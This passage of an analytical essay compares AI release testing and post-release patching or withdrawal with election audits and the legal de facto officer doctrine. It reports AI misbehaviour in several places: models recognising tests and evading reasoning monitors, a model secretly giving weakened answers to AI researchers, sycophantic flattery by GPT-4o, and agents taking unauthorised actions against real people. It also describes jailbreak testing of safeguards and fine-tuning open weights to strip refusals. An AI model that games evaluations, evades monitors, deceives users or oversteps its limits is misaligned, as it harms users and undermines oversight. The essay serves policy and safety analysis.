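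None of the 16 thought the model could do the whole job with the tools available then or soon. Some thought it might already come close with good enough scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and organises its work. In one of Anthropic's own tests, an experimental scaffold more than doubled the model's performance, which gives this view some support. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that being confident of this was "becoming increasingly difficult".

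Anthropic's conclusion may well have been right. Employees who know the job are sensible people to ask, and fully replacing a researcher is a very high bar. But the company had completed its planned tests and the results were no longer clear, so it finished the assessment by judgement.

OpenAI had a similar problem with ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent, but OpenAI was concerned about contamination, meaning that the model may have seen the problems or their solutions in its training data. OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. GPT-6 Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on these, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. New tests like this one recover some of the lost information, but developers have to keep building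 them, and 20 problems is a small sample.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested, whereas a ballot stays the same when an auditor examines it. OpenAI uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for cases in which a model reasons, in its chain of thought, about how someone will grade or reward its answer. Such reasoning makes good behaviour in the test harder to interpret, although it doesn't prove that the model would act worse elsewhere.

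This problem persists in newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The second finding makes the first more worrying, because reading a model's reasoning is one of the main ways to notice that it has recognised a test.

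More trials don't fix the problem of models recognising tests. If a model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in all of those, only 3,000 of 30,000 clean trials are evidence of how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real. The upper bound on its failure rate in such situations rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and evaluators usually can't tell which 3,000 trials to count.

Developers have tried some countermeasures. Anthropic tried inhibiting Opus 4.6's internal representations of being evaluated, and tested how the model behaved with these inhibited. It also drew on reports from staff who had used the model and on data from outside users who had opted in to a pilot. OpenAI used a simulation based on internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent, to forecast how often GPT-6 Astra would misbehave in real use.

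Election officials solved a version of this problem by auditing real votes. Passing a test beforehand is not enough, because malicious software in a scanner could count test ballots correctly and then miscount on election day. The equivalent for a model is to check what it does in real use, but most real use comes after release, too late for an audit that must finish before release.

### Finishing against a fixed standard

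A defender of release gates could reply that a safety audit can finish when it meets a standard fixed in advance, even if it doesn't prove the model safe. A risk-limiting election audit stops when it meets a chosen risk limit, without proving that the reported winner won. It also relies on the paper trail and doesn't check whether the campaign was fair.

This is the only meaning of "finished" that makes sense as a condition for release. Developers could never release a model if they first had to prove it safe, and a rule that only required them to complete the audit's steps would let them release it whatever the evaluators found.

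But a fixed standard needs more than a pass mark. The table lists what such a standard might contain, next to the matching parts of a risk-limiting audit. The figures for the safety audit are invented for illustration.

| Part of the standard | Risk-limiting audit | Safety audit |
|---|---|---|
| What auditors check | The ballots in one race | One version of a model, with its instructions, filters and tools |
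| Question | Did the reported winner win? | Do the safeguards block requests for help with making dangerous pathogens? |
| Cases | Random draws from a list of all ballots | 30,000 independent requests that the developer has not seen, and 500 hours of attacks by specialists |
| Who decides each case | Officials, under rules for reading ballots | Named experts, under written scoring rules |
| When to stop | The running number reaches 20 | No failures in the sample, and no attack that works repeatedly |
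| Check on the evidence | The paper trail is complete | The test is not saturated, and the model does not behave better when it recognises it |
| If the evidence falls short | Count every ballot by hand | Withhold the model, or change it and start again |

Evaluators could finish an audit like this one. The result would show that this version of the model rarely fails on requests like those in the sample, and that its safeguards withstood a stated amount of effort by people of stated skill. It would be much weaker evidence about stronger attackers or a version with different tools.

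A standard fixed in advance can still be too lenient. A developer could require 300 clean trials where 30,000 are needed, and then truthfully report that the audit was complete. Georgia's legislature caps the risk limit, so election officials can't choose a limit of 40 percent to save work. A release gate would need a similar cap, set by someone other than the developer.

Letting a developer change the model and restart the audit can also weaken the standard. A model whose true failure rate is 1 in 10,000 has about a 5 percent chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. If the developer makes a trivial patch after each failed audit and tries again with new requests, the model has a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. BRAVO avoids this problem because auditors never discard the ballots they have already drawn. A safety standard would have to limit the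 number of attempts, or count earlier failures in later audits unless the developer can show that the patch fixed their cause.

The last row of the table is the hardest to write. Anthropic had set its threshold scores in advance, but when Opus 4.6 reached them, the company turned to expert judgement. This is like election officials asking poll workers who they thought had won because the running number had stalled at 8. More cautiously, Anthropic also wrote a report on the model's sabotage risk to the standard required for models above the threshold, so that complying with its policy would not depend on such a subjective assessment. Like a hand count, this meant the company no longer had to decide a doubtful question on weak evidence. But a hand count would also answer the question, and the report couldn't show which side of the threshold the model was on.

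Withholding a model has the same limitation and costs more. A hand count takes a predictable amount of work and ends with a winner, whereas a developer that withholds a model loses revenue for an unknown period and may learn nothing new about whether the model is safe. The developer will be strongly tempted to relax the standard when the evidence falls short, so it has to make a binding choice of fallback before testing begins.

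## What can be undone after an official takes office

The case for finishing election audits before certification depends on mistakes becoming harder to fix once the winner takes office. A court or legislature can still take away an official's title to the office (the legal right to hold it). But what the official has already done in office, such as hiring staff, passing ordinances or sentencing defendants, generally stands.

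Suppose a county commissioner takes office in January, casts the deciding vote for a road contract in March, and loses the seat in June because a court finds that the opponent won the election. The opponent serves the rest of the term, but the contractor keeps the contract.

### The de facto officer doctrine

The de facto officer doctrine protects the contractor. Under this rule, the acts of an apparent official generally stand even if the official's title to the office proves defective. Lawyers call a fully lawful official an officer de jure and a merely apparent one an officer de facto. Lawrence (2010) explains in *The Law of De Facto Officers*, a guide to the North Carolina cases, that the difference matters mainly when someone challenges the official's title directly, because only an officer de facto would then lose the office.

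North Carolina's courts have often used a list of conditions from an 1871 Connecticut case. Someone who carries out the duties of an office is a de facto officer in any of these situations:

- Nobody can show a proper election or appointment, but the person has acted as the official in a way that leads people to assume that everything is in order.
- The election or appointment was valid, but the person skipped a required step, such as taking the oath.
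- The election or appointment was void because the person was ineligible, the body responsible lacked the power, or something went wrong in the process, and the public didn't know.
- The election or appointment followed a law that a court later struck down.

A candidate who takes office because of a miscount would normally fit the third description.

The main justification is that the public has to rely on officials and can't investigate each one's appointment first. In an 1844 case, a defendant in a land dispute argued that an earlier sale was invalid because the constable who gave notice of it was not legally in office. The constable had been appointed in November, but the law called for January or February. The court upheld the sale, reasoning that "the business of life could not go on" otherwise.

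Courts apply this reasoning to major acts as well as routine ones. Two North Carolina beach towns let property owners who lived elsewhere vote for their boards. The state supreme court found both voting systems unconstitutional but still let the boards issue bonds.

### Quo warranto

Another justification for the doctrine is that disputes about who has the right to an office belong in a proceeding designed for them. That proceeding is traditionally quo warranto (Latin for "by what authority"), a lawsuit in which a court decides whether someone holds an office lawfully. In North Carolina, the attorney general can bring one at any time while the person is in office. A private citizen needs the attorney general's permission, which is usually easy to get, and must sue within 90 days after the person takes or claims the office. If the court finds that the person holds the office unlawfully, it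 removes them.

People usually can't challenge an official's right to office in a lawsuit about something else, a tactic lawyers call a collateral attack. In 1857 the town of Trenton, North Carolina, held its first elections in more than a decade, and the new commissioners banned hogs from running loose. One man took his impounded hog back by force. When the commissioners sued, he argued that they had no right to their offices. The state supreme court accepted that they might lose a quo warranto case, which directly challenges an official's right to office, but nobody had brought one, so the ordinance was valid.

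Without this rule, a court could decide an official's right to office in a case to which the official wasn't a party. Every fine, tax bill and arrest could lead to another trial of the same election, and different judges could reach different answers.

Challengers can also file a quo warranto suit after the other deadlines have passed. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission notes that recounts have to end before the winner takes office, and challengers often have only days to file an election contest. NTFEC says that North Carolina still allows quo warranto suits over election results, though they are rarely used and aren't on the fast timetable of a contest. An audit finished a month after an official took office could therefore still supply evidence for removing that official.

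### The superintendent of North Little Rock

The Arkansas Supreme Court's *Gardner v. Goss* (1921) shows what happens to an official's acts when a court later overturns the election. The school board of North Little Rock hired Gardner as superintendent in May 1919, for a term ending on July 1, 1921. The district held a school election on May 15, 1920, and Machin and Moore received certificates of election as directors. Two rivals, Ryan and Bennett, contested the result.

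On June 21, with the contest still pending, the board dismissed Gardner. Machin, Moore and three of the four other directors voted for the dismissal, and the board soon hired a man named Davis instead. The county court decided the contest in favour of Ryan and Bennett on August 16. In September the circuit court removed Machin and Moore.

Gardner refused to leave. He announced that he would open the schools himself, with the support of a local group, the School Improvement League, and a court ordered him and the League not to interfere with Davis. On appeal, Gardner argued that the dismissal would have lacked a majority without the votes of the two ousted directors, who had gained their seats through a fraudulent election. He also argued that the doctrine protects only people who deal with an apparent official in good faith, and that Davis knew about the defect in the directors' title.

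The Arkansas Supreme Court ruled against Gardner on January 24, 1921. It accepted that the two directors' votes had carried the resolution and that they had voted after the contest began. But it held that the directors were de facto officers, so their votes counted. The court also held that even if the dismissal was wrongful, Gardner's remedy was to sue for breach of contract. The contract had about a year left at $280 a month, so the claim might have been worth around $3,360.

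The contest ended three months after the election, which is fast for litigation but was still too slow to save Gardner's job. Everyone involved could have known that the directors' seats were in dispute, but a pending challenge didn't suspend the directors' powers. The new board could presumably have rehired Gardner, but it might then have owed Davis damages.

An official's decision can also remain in effect long after that official's right to hold office has ended. In the Ohio Supreme Court's *State ex rel. Paul v. Russell* (1954), a county school board had appointed a superintendent by three votes out of five. One of the three came from a member whose appointment had arguably lapsed a few weeks earlier. The court held that the member was at least a de facto officer, and the superintendent kept an appointment that ran for another three and a half years. The court added that the de facto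 officer doctrine exists to protect the public and third parties, not the official whose title is in doubt.

### Where the doctrine stops

The doctrine doesn't cover usurpers, who take over an office without even an apparent right to it. Lawrence describes an election in New Hanover County in which a registrar's clerk borrowed the registration books, refused to give them back, and ran the polling place himself. In 1891 the North Carolina Supreme Court refused to count any of the precinct's votes. Former officials also count as usurpers if they keep acting after they resign or a successor takes over.

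North Carolina's courts also treat people who hold more public offices than the state constitution allows as usurpers, and for that reason they threw out a school board's decision to merge five high schools. Lawrence is right to find these rulings troubling, because voters and parents had no more reason to doubt those board members than to doubt a council member with an undiscovered felony conviction, whose vote the same court had counted.

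The outcome also changes when two rivals both act as the official. Granville County once had two school boards, and each appointed its own superintendent. The court decided which board was lawful, and that board's choice prevailed. Certification usually prevents such contests, because only the person with the certificate takes up the work. Ryan and Bennett weren't running a rival board in North Little Rock, so the court had no competing decision to prefer.

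The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ryder v. United States* (1995) set a different limit. Ryder, a member of the Coast Guard, appealed a conviction for drug offences to a panel of three military judges. The general counsel of the Department of Transportation had appointed two of them, both civilians, without the constitutional power to do so. Ryder objected while the case was still before the panel. A higher military court agreed that the appointments were invalid but upheld the conviction because it considered the judges' acts valid de facto.

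The Supreme Court reversed unanimously. It held that anyone who makes a timely constitutional challenge to the appointment of an officer deciding their case is entitled to a ruling on it, and to appropriate relief if they are right. Otherwise people would have little reason to object. In three cases from the 1890s, the Court had turned away defendants who challenged a judge's authority only after the judge had sentenced them.

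Ryder won a new hearing before a properly appointed panel, not an acquittal. Both sides agreed that the defect affected no more than ten pending appeals, so the decision caused little disruption. The decision probably wouldn't have helped Gardner, who was contesting a dismissal by elected school directors, not a ruling by an unconstitutionally appointed judge.

In *Nguyen v. United States* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court again declined to apply the doctrine, this time to an appeals panel that included a judge from a territorial court. How far courts should go in undoing the acts of federal officials remains disputed. Judge Aileen Cannon has applied a rule that voids everything an improperly appointed official does. A post on the Yale Journal on Regulation site objects that she disregarded *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976). In that case, the Court found that Congress had unlawfully appointed four members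 of the Federal Election Commission but left the commission's past acts in place.

Courts have mostly let elected officials' past acts stand. In 1972 the Supreme Court held that laws remained valid even though the legislators who passed them had been elected from unconstitutional districts.

### Corrections before and after the oath

Four disputed elections show what changes when a correction comes after the oath of office. In two of them, the courts stepped in first.

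On September 1, 2017, Kenya's Supreme Court annulled the August 8 presidential election before the declared winner, President Uhuru Kenyatta, could take the oath for a second term. The constitution delays the oath until the court has decided any petition against the result. The main opposition candidate, Raila Odinga, boycotted the new election on October 26. Kenyatta won it and took the oath on November 28.

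Justice Allison Riggs of the North Carolina Supreme Court led the November 2024 race for her seat by 734 votes. Her opponent, Jefferson Griffin, asked for more than 60,000 ballots to be thrown out, mostly because voters' registration records were missing information. In January 2025 the court barred the election board from certifying Riggs while the case continued. A federal judge ruled for Riggs on May 5, Griffin conceded two days later, and Riggs took the oath on May 13. She had stayed on the court throughout. As Lawrence explains, North Carolina law keeps outgoing officials in office until their successors qualify and treats them as fully lawful officers.

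In Malawi, President Peter Mutharika was sworn in for a new term in May 2019 after winning 38.5 percent of the vote and beating Lazarus Chakwera by 159,000 votes. On February 3, 2020, the High Court annulled the election and ordered a new one within 150 days. TheNigeriaLawyer (2020) reported that Mutharika would remain president until the new election, but that the presidency and vice-presidency would return to their status before the annulled one. This restored Saulos Chilima, one of the two candidates who had brought the case, to the vice-presidency.

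Mutharika had governed for eight months after the election when the court annulled it. The electoral commission asked the court to suspend the ruling, partly because of the cost of a new election. Africanews' *Malawi top court throws out Mutharika's appeal on poll annulment* (2020) reported that the court refused. The appeal court upheld the annulment on May 8 in *Mutharika & Anor. v Chilima & Anor* (Malawi Supreme Court of Appeal, 2020), and Chakwera, the other petitioner, won the new election on June 23. According to the Malawian newspaper The Nation, Mutharika later complained that the petitioners had never shown that the irregularities affected the result.

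Robertson (1995), in *Election Fraud*, describes a messier case in Pennsylvania, a special election for a state senate seat in Philadelphia on November 2, 1993. Bruce Marks, a Republican, led by 564 votes on the voting machines, but William Stinson, a Democrat, won 1,396 of the 1,767 absentee votes and finished 461 ahead. Marks had gone to court the day before the election but won no relief from the state courts or the election board.

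The Senate seated Stinson on November 22. He cast the 25th vote in favour, according to press reports reprinted in the Pennsylvania Senate's *Legislative Journal* (1994). His seating left each party with 25 seats. Because the Democratic lieutenant governor could break ties on procedural votes, the Democrats controlled the committee chairs and the schedule.

A federal judge, Clarence Newcomer, heard the evidence in February. *Marks v. Stinson* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, 1994) records that Stinson's campaign had told Latino and African-American voters about a "new way to vote" from home. Election officials had secretly given the campaign absentee ballots in bulk, though the law required them to send the ballots to voters. On February 18, Newcomer barred Stinson from acting as a senator and ordered officials to certify Marks based on the machine votes alone.

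They did so, but an appeals court stopped Marks from taking the oath, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Appeals court blocks Marks from Pa. Senate* (1994). In March the court rejected the decision to throw out every absentee ballot, because some voters had cast theirs lawfully. Newcomer then used a statistician's evidence to work out who would have won without the fraud, and ruled for Marks again on April 26. Two days later a Senate committee sent the full Senate a resolution to seat Marks, and his arrival gave the Republicans a 26–24 majority, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Marks hopes for clearcut win* (1994). The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 1995, a month after the term had expired.

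| Dispute | From the first vote to a settled officeholder | Who held the office in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya, 2017 | Under 4 months | The president, still serving the previous term |
| North Carolina, 2024–25 | 6 months | The sitting justice, held over from the previous term |
| Pennsylvania, 1993–94 | About 6 months | The certified winner for 3 months, then a seat in dispute |
| Malawi, 2019–20 | 13 months | The declared winner |

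Acting before the oath in the North Carolina dispute kept anyone from using the powers of the office based on a doubtful result, though the dispute was not resolved any faster than the Pennsylvania one.

Delaying certification can also do harm. If Griffin had been the rightful winner, the delay would have kept the wrong person on the court for months, and losing candidates have a reason to sue if a lawsuit can delay the certificate. For some offices, the incumbent can't stay on until a successor is certified, so the seat is left empty. North Carolina's Ninth Congressional District had no representative for eight months in 2019 because the state board refused to certify a result tainted by absentee-ballot fraud and ordered a new election.

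An earlier audit would not have prevented the Pennsylvania or North Carolina dispute, because both were about which ballots officials should have counted, not whether they counted them correctly.

### What is lost for good

Officials can be removed after they take office. Courts removed Machin, Moore and Stinson, and Malawi replaced a president. Removal may involve months of litigation, an empty seat or a second election. Like withdrawing an AI model, it prevents further acts but does not undo earlier ones.

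Lost time can't be restored. The senate term that Marks won still ended in December 1994, even though the dispute had used up about five months of it. For three of those months, the Democrats ran the chamber with Stinson's vote. A new majority can repeal a law, but it can't go back and hold the votes that the old majority kept off the schedule.

Most official acts fall in between. A lawful board can repeal an ordinance or cancel a road, but it may still have to pay the bondholders and the contractor. An elected successor may have to wait years for an appointee's term to end. Much of this permanence is a legal choice, made to protect people who relied on the official. Ryder's appeal shows that courts can choose differently when someone objects in time and few other people would suffer. But courts cannot undo a demolition or a prison sentence already served.

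Whether the true result can be recovered depends on what went wrong. If officials miscounted the ballots but kept them safe, they can recount them a year later and find out who won. In Philadelphia, officials had separated the absentee ballots from their envelopes and mixed them to keep the votes secret, so nobody could pick out the unlawful ones. A court must then estimate the result or order a new election, and a new election doesn't recover the old result. Robertson points out that turnout tends to fall, the honest candidate has to pay for a second campaign, and the cheat gets another chance to win. In Kenya, the main challenger didn't take part in the second vote.

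## What can be undone after a model is released

A developer can shut down a hosted model within hours, whereas removing Stinson from the Pennsylvania Senate took three months and annulling Malawi's presidential election took eight. Nobody can shut down an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Withdrawing either kind of model does not reverse what it did before anyone noticed the problem.

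### How developers patch a hosted model

Users receive a patch to a hosted model without installing anything. Developers can intervene in five main ways, which differ in speed and in what they can break.

The quickest fix after release is usually to rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, a hosted model released in June 2026, reports that the model responded harmlessly to 96.94 percent of harmful test requests without a system prompt and to 98.51 percent in the claude.ai app, which has one. The failure rate was about half as high in the app, but the model also refused 0.49 percent of harmless requests there, up from 0.01 percent. A new prompt for the app also doesn't change the products that customers build on the model with their own system prompts.

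Developers can also change the filters, which are separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs. In Fable 5's hacking filter, a small program reads the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block it. Developers can retrain a filter without changing the model, but they need examples of the attack they want to stop and time to test the result. A stricter filter usually blocks more legitimate work.

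A developer can close accounts within hours, without understanding what went wrong. It can ban one attacker, limit a model to vetted customers or cut everyone off. But a banned attacker may return under another name, and cutting everyone off also stops all the useful work.

Further training changes the model's weights, so it affects every user. It is slower, and its results are harder to predict because training that corrects one behaviour may shift others. Developers often put it off. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic found that the underlying model was too willing to give specific guidance on using illegal drugs. The company rewrote the default system prompt to rule out advice on doses and combinations, and left the retraining for future models.

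Finally, a developer can roll back to an earlier version, which can take about a day. This works only if the developer has kept a version that is good enough, and users lose whatever the newer one did better.

### What testers found before Fable 5's release

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a few organisations because the model was so good at hacking. Anthropic thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a wider release, but it released a public model of the same class less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

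That release, on Tuesday, June 9, was one new model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of vetted partners. Claude Fable 5, which went to the public, had the same weights, but its filters blocked requests about hacking and advanced biology or passed them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The safety of the public release therefore depended heavily on the filters.

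Anthropic says the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards before launch. Testers looked for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past them. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one task or a few, while a universal one unlocks most of what the safeguards are meant to block. According to the system card, nobody found a universal jailbreak, but several testers made some progress towards one.

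| Tester | What they attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar filters | Two narrow jailbreaks in about 100,000 attempts |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | No successful jailbreak in 2,000 submissions |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Completed 5 percent of hacking tasks, compared with 57 percent on Opus 4.8 |
| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Opus 4.8 with similar filters | Exploited a flaw in the Firefox browser, after five days spent adapting an earlier attack to the launch filters |
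| UK AISI | Fable 5's launch filters | Got answers to single hacking questions within hours, and some steps of longer tasks after about two more days |

The bounty results are weaker evidence than they look, because participants lacked two abilities that real attackers often have. They couldn't automate their attacks through direct access to the model, or go back to an earlier point in a conversation after a filter had blocked them.

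UK AISI's interim results are the most worrying, partly because its testers were still developing their attack when Anthropic released Fable 5. They had not yet got the model to complete long hacking tasks reliably, but thought changes to the attack might make this possible. UK AISI cautioned that the time its testers had needed was not a measure of how strong the filters were compared with other models'.

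Anthropic expected the filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and said that breaking them was extremely difficult but possible. Someone reported a narrow jailbreak within days of release, which was roughly in line with the test results.

### The shutdown on June 12

Anthropic made its first correction two days after release, to a safeguard unrelated to hacking. At launch, Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers to some people working on frontier AI models without telling them. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic (Fortune, 2026). Many users were angry. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's apology for making "the wrong tradeoff". From June 11, the system card described a visible safeguard instead, which passes such requests to an Opus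 model.

The next day, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a government directive imposing export controls on both models. The directive required it to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including those it employed. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. About four hours after the order, Amazon's cloud service announced that it was revoking access in all regions at Anthropic's request, according to the copy of its notice in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). This was the first time a government's intervention had led a company to suspend general access to a model, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

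Accounts of the reason differ. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, described it as a jailbreak that gave access to Mythos 5 and threatened national security, and said the White House was worried about China gaining access. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller finding, in which the researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code to demonstrate an exploit. Anthropic reported that every other model it tried could write the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

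In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. It objected to recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow jailbreak, and argued that the same standard would stop nearly all new frontier releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the problem look small. But its comparison with other models is specific enough for others to check, whereas the directive, by Anthropic's account, gave no details of the security concern.

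### What changed before the return

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the export controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms on July 1, nearly three weeks after the shutdown. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited a little longer.

The main technical change was a new filter trained to recognise the method in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks that method in more than 99 percent of cases. The filter also causes more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, CAISI, the US government's testing centre, tried the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

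Anthropic's explanation of its filters helps show why the two sides could read the same evidence so differently. It sets them to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, so an attacker who gets slightly past a filter may reach only tasks that were never dangerous. Anthropic said the filter failure Amazon found was of this kind and gave nobody a hacking ability that only a Mythos-class model has.

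There was no agreed scale for judging how serious a jailbreak was. After the dispute, Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic and the government had agreed on such a scale before June 9, testers would have known which findings should stop the release. This might also have prevented a shutdown of nearly three weeks over a finding that was perhaps trivial.

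Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and technical staff to work with its testers.

Anthropic kept changing Fable's safeguards after the model's return. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reported complaints that the model now blocked basic biology questions and more coding tasks. Anthropic had said in its launch announcement that the filters were stricter than ideal and that it meant to refine them. In August it cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85 percent, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1, released on September 1, adjusted the safety measures further.

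### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. The company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the older version back before paying users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

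The faulty update was itself a patch. OpenAI had made five major updates to the model in ChatGPT in less than a year, each involving further training. This one combined several changes that had looked good separately, including one that used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

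OpenAI had tested the update before release. The standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the good results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. A rule that the planned tests be finished before release would have made no difference, because OpenAI had finished them and the model had passed.

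The rollback was still a success within its limits. OpenAI had a recent version that people already knew, and it could switch everyone back without asking them. In June 2026, Anthropic's customers had to switch to a different model, Opus 4.8, which was noticeably weaker at some tasks.

In both cases the developer acted quickly once somebody had decided to act. How long it takes to notice a problem may matter far more. Suppose a flaw causes 100 seriously harmful answers a day. It will cause 500 if the developer finds and fixes it in five days, but about 18,000 if nobody notices it for six months, even if the shutdown then takes only four hours. Sycophancy was easy to notice because users saw it in their own conversations and complained, but someone who gets useful help with a weapon will not complain.

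### Why nobody can recall open weights

OpenAI postponed the release of its open-weight model in July 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company needed time to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back." OpenAI released the gpt-oss models the following month.

Once people run a model on their own computers, the developer doesn't see how they use it and can't stop them by closing an account. The developer can delete the weights from its website, but other people can post their copies elsewhere. It can also publish a corrected version, but each user decides whether to install it. A careful business probably will, but someone who wants the dangerous version will keep it.

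A licence helps only a little. A developer may be able to sue a company that breaks the terms, but it can't sue a user it can't identify, and it wouldn't find every copy even with a court order.

Safeguards are also easier to remove when a model's weights are open. The system prompt and filters are separate from the weights, so a downloader can leave them out. For example, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, so if Anthropic had posted Fable 5's weights for download, it would in effect have given everyone Mythos 5.

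Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, and that training is in the weights. But someone who downloads the weights can train the model further on examples in which it complies. This usually takes far less computing power than building the model did, because the model already has the abilities and the new training only has to remove the refusals. Anthropic ran its biology tests on a version of its new model without the usual harmlessness safeguards, so that refusals wouldn't hide what the model could do. A downloader would also want a version that doesn't refuse.

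Developers can make this harder by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Anyone who downloads the model then has to train it on that material, which takes more data and skill. But developers have to leave it out before release and can't strengthen the protection later.

Some users consider it an advantage that nobody can withdraw an open-weight model. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 within hours because of a dispute they had no part in, whereas a hospital or company running downloaded weights would have kept its model. But this also limits what a government can achieve by ordering a shutdown. Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot, a Chinese developer known for open-weight models, was one of the models that could produce the demonstration in Amazon's report. If people already have copies of a model that can do the same thing, suspending the hosted one removes little of the danger.

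### What a patch leaves behind

Information that a model has given out can't be taken back, though it can sometimes be made less useful. If a model reveals a flaw in a program, the program's maker can fix the flaw, and the information loses its value as people install the fix. There may be no comparable fix for information about biological weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups with such weapons, and a new filter wouldn't take away what a group had already learned.

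Good records can limit the damage. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks and stop attacks, though it admits that the policy hurts it with customers. If it discovers a jailbreak while it still has the records, it may be able to learn who used it and what they received. If it discovered a flaw after six months, it would have records of only the last month.

AI agents, which use tools and carry out tasks on their own, can also have effects that remain after they are shut down. UK AISI disclosed an incident in which agents in a routine hacking evaluation took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Shutting down an agent prevents further actions, but it doesn't unsend a message or restore a deleted file. Someone else who knows about the damage may be able to repair it, for instance from a backup.

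Someone may also have copied some of the model's abilities through distillation, which means sending it many requests, collecting the answers and training a second model to imitate them. The second model runs on its owner's computers, so patching the original does not change it. If the owner publishes the second model's weights, some of the hosted model's abilities become permanently available.

Distillation trains a second model only on answers collected from the first, so it may produce a considerably weaker model than stealing the weights would. Fable 5 has filters meant to detect distillation, and imitators had only three days to collect answers before the shutdown. They would have much more time with a model that stayed public for a year.

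Finally, people come to rely on a model. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5, requests for it through Netlify, which hosts websites and connects them to AI models, began to fail, according to Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for affected businesses, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised them to check, before switching to another model, whether their contracts, data rules or validation procedures required a new review.

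OpenAI admitted that it hadn't paid enough attention to how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes one person who tested the sycophantic version by pretending to have an eating disorder and asking for encouragement. ChatGPT replied with lines celebrating hunger. If someone with a real eating disorder got a similar reply that week, the rollback could not undo any harm it caused.

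Shutting down a model also becomes more disruptive the longer it has been available, because customers come to rely on it. Fable 5's customers had only three days to build it into their work. Withdrawing a model that had run hospital schedules or fraud checks for two years could itself do serious harm, so the developer would have good reason to hesitate, even with strong evidence of a flaw.

### Patching a model and removing an official

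| | Elected official | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop further acts? | A court or legislature | The developer, sometimes on a government's orders | Only each person who has a copy |
| How long does it take? | Usually months | Hours or days after the decision | It may never happen |
| What happens to earlier acts? | They generally stand | Their effects remain | Their effects remain |
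| Can someone reverse them? | Often, by repeal, though perhaps at a cost | Sometimes, by repairing the damage | Sometimes, by repairing the damage |
| Who or what takes over? | The rightful winner, a temporary holder or nobody | An earlier or weaker model | Nothing, because the copies keep running |

Removing an official and patching a model both change only what happens next, but for different reasons. Under the de facto officer doctrine, courts choose to preserve an official's past acts, and they can make exceptions, as the Supreme Court did for Ryder. The effects of a model's harmful answers last without anyone choosing to preserve them, and no court can make someone forget a dangerous recipe that a model gave them.

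In other ways, an official's mistakes last longer than a model's. An ordinance applies to everyone in town until somebody repeals it. A model's bad answer has no authority, and most bad answers probably have no effect because readers ignore them or check them elsewhere.

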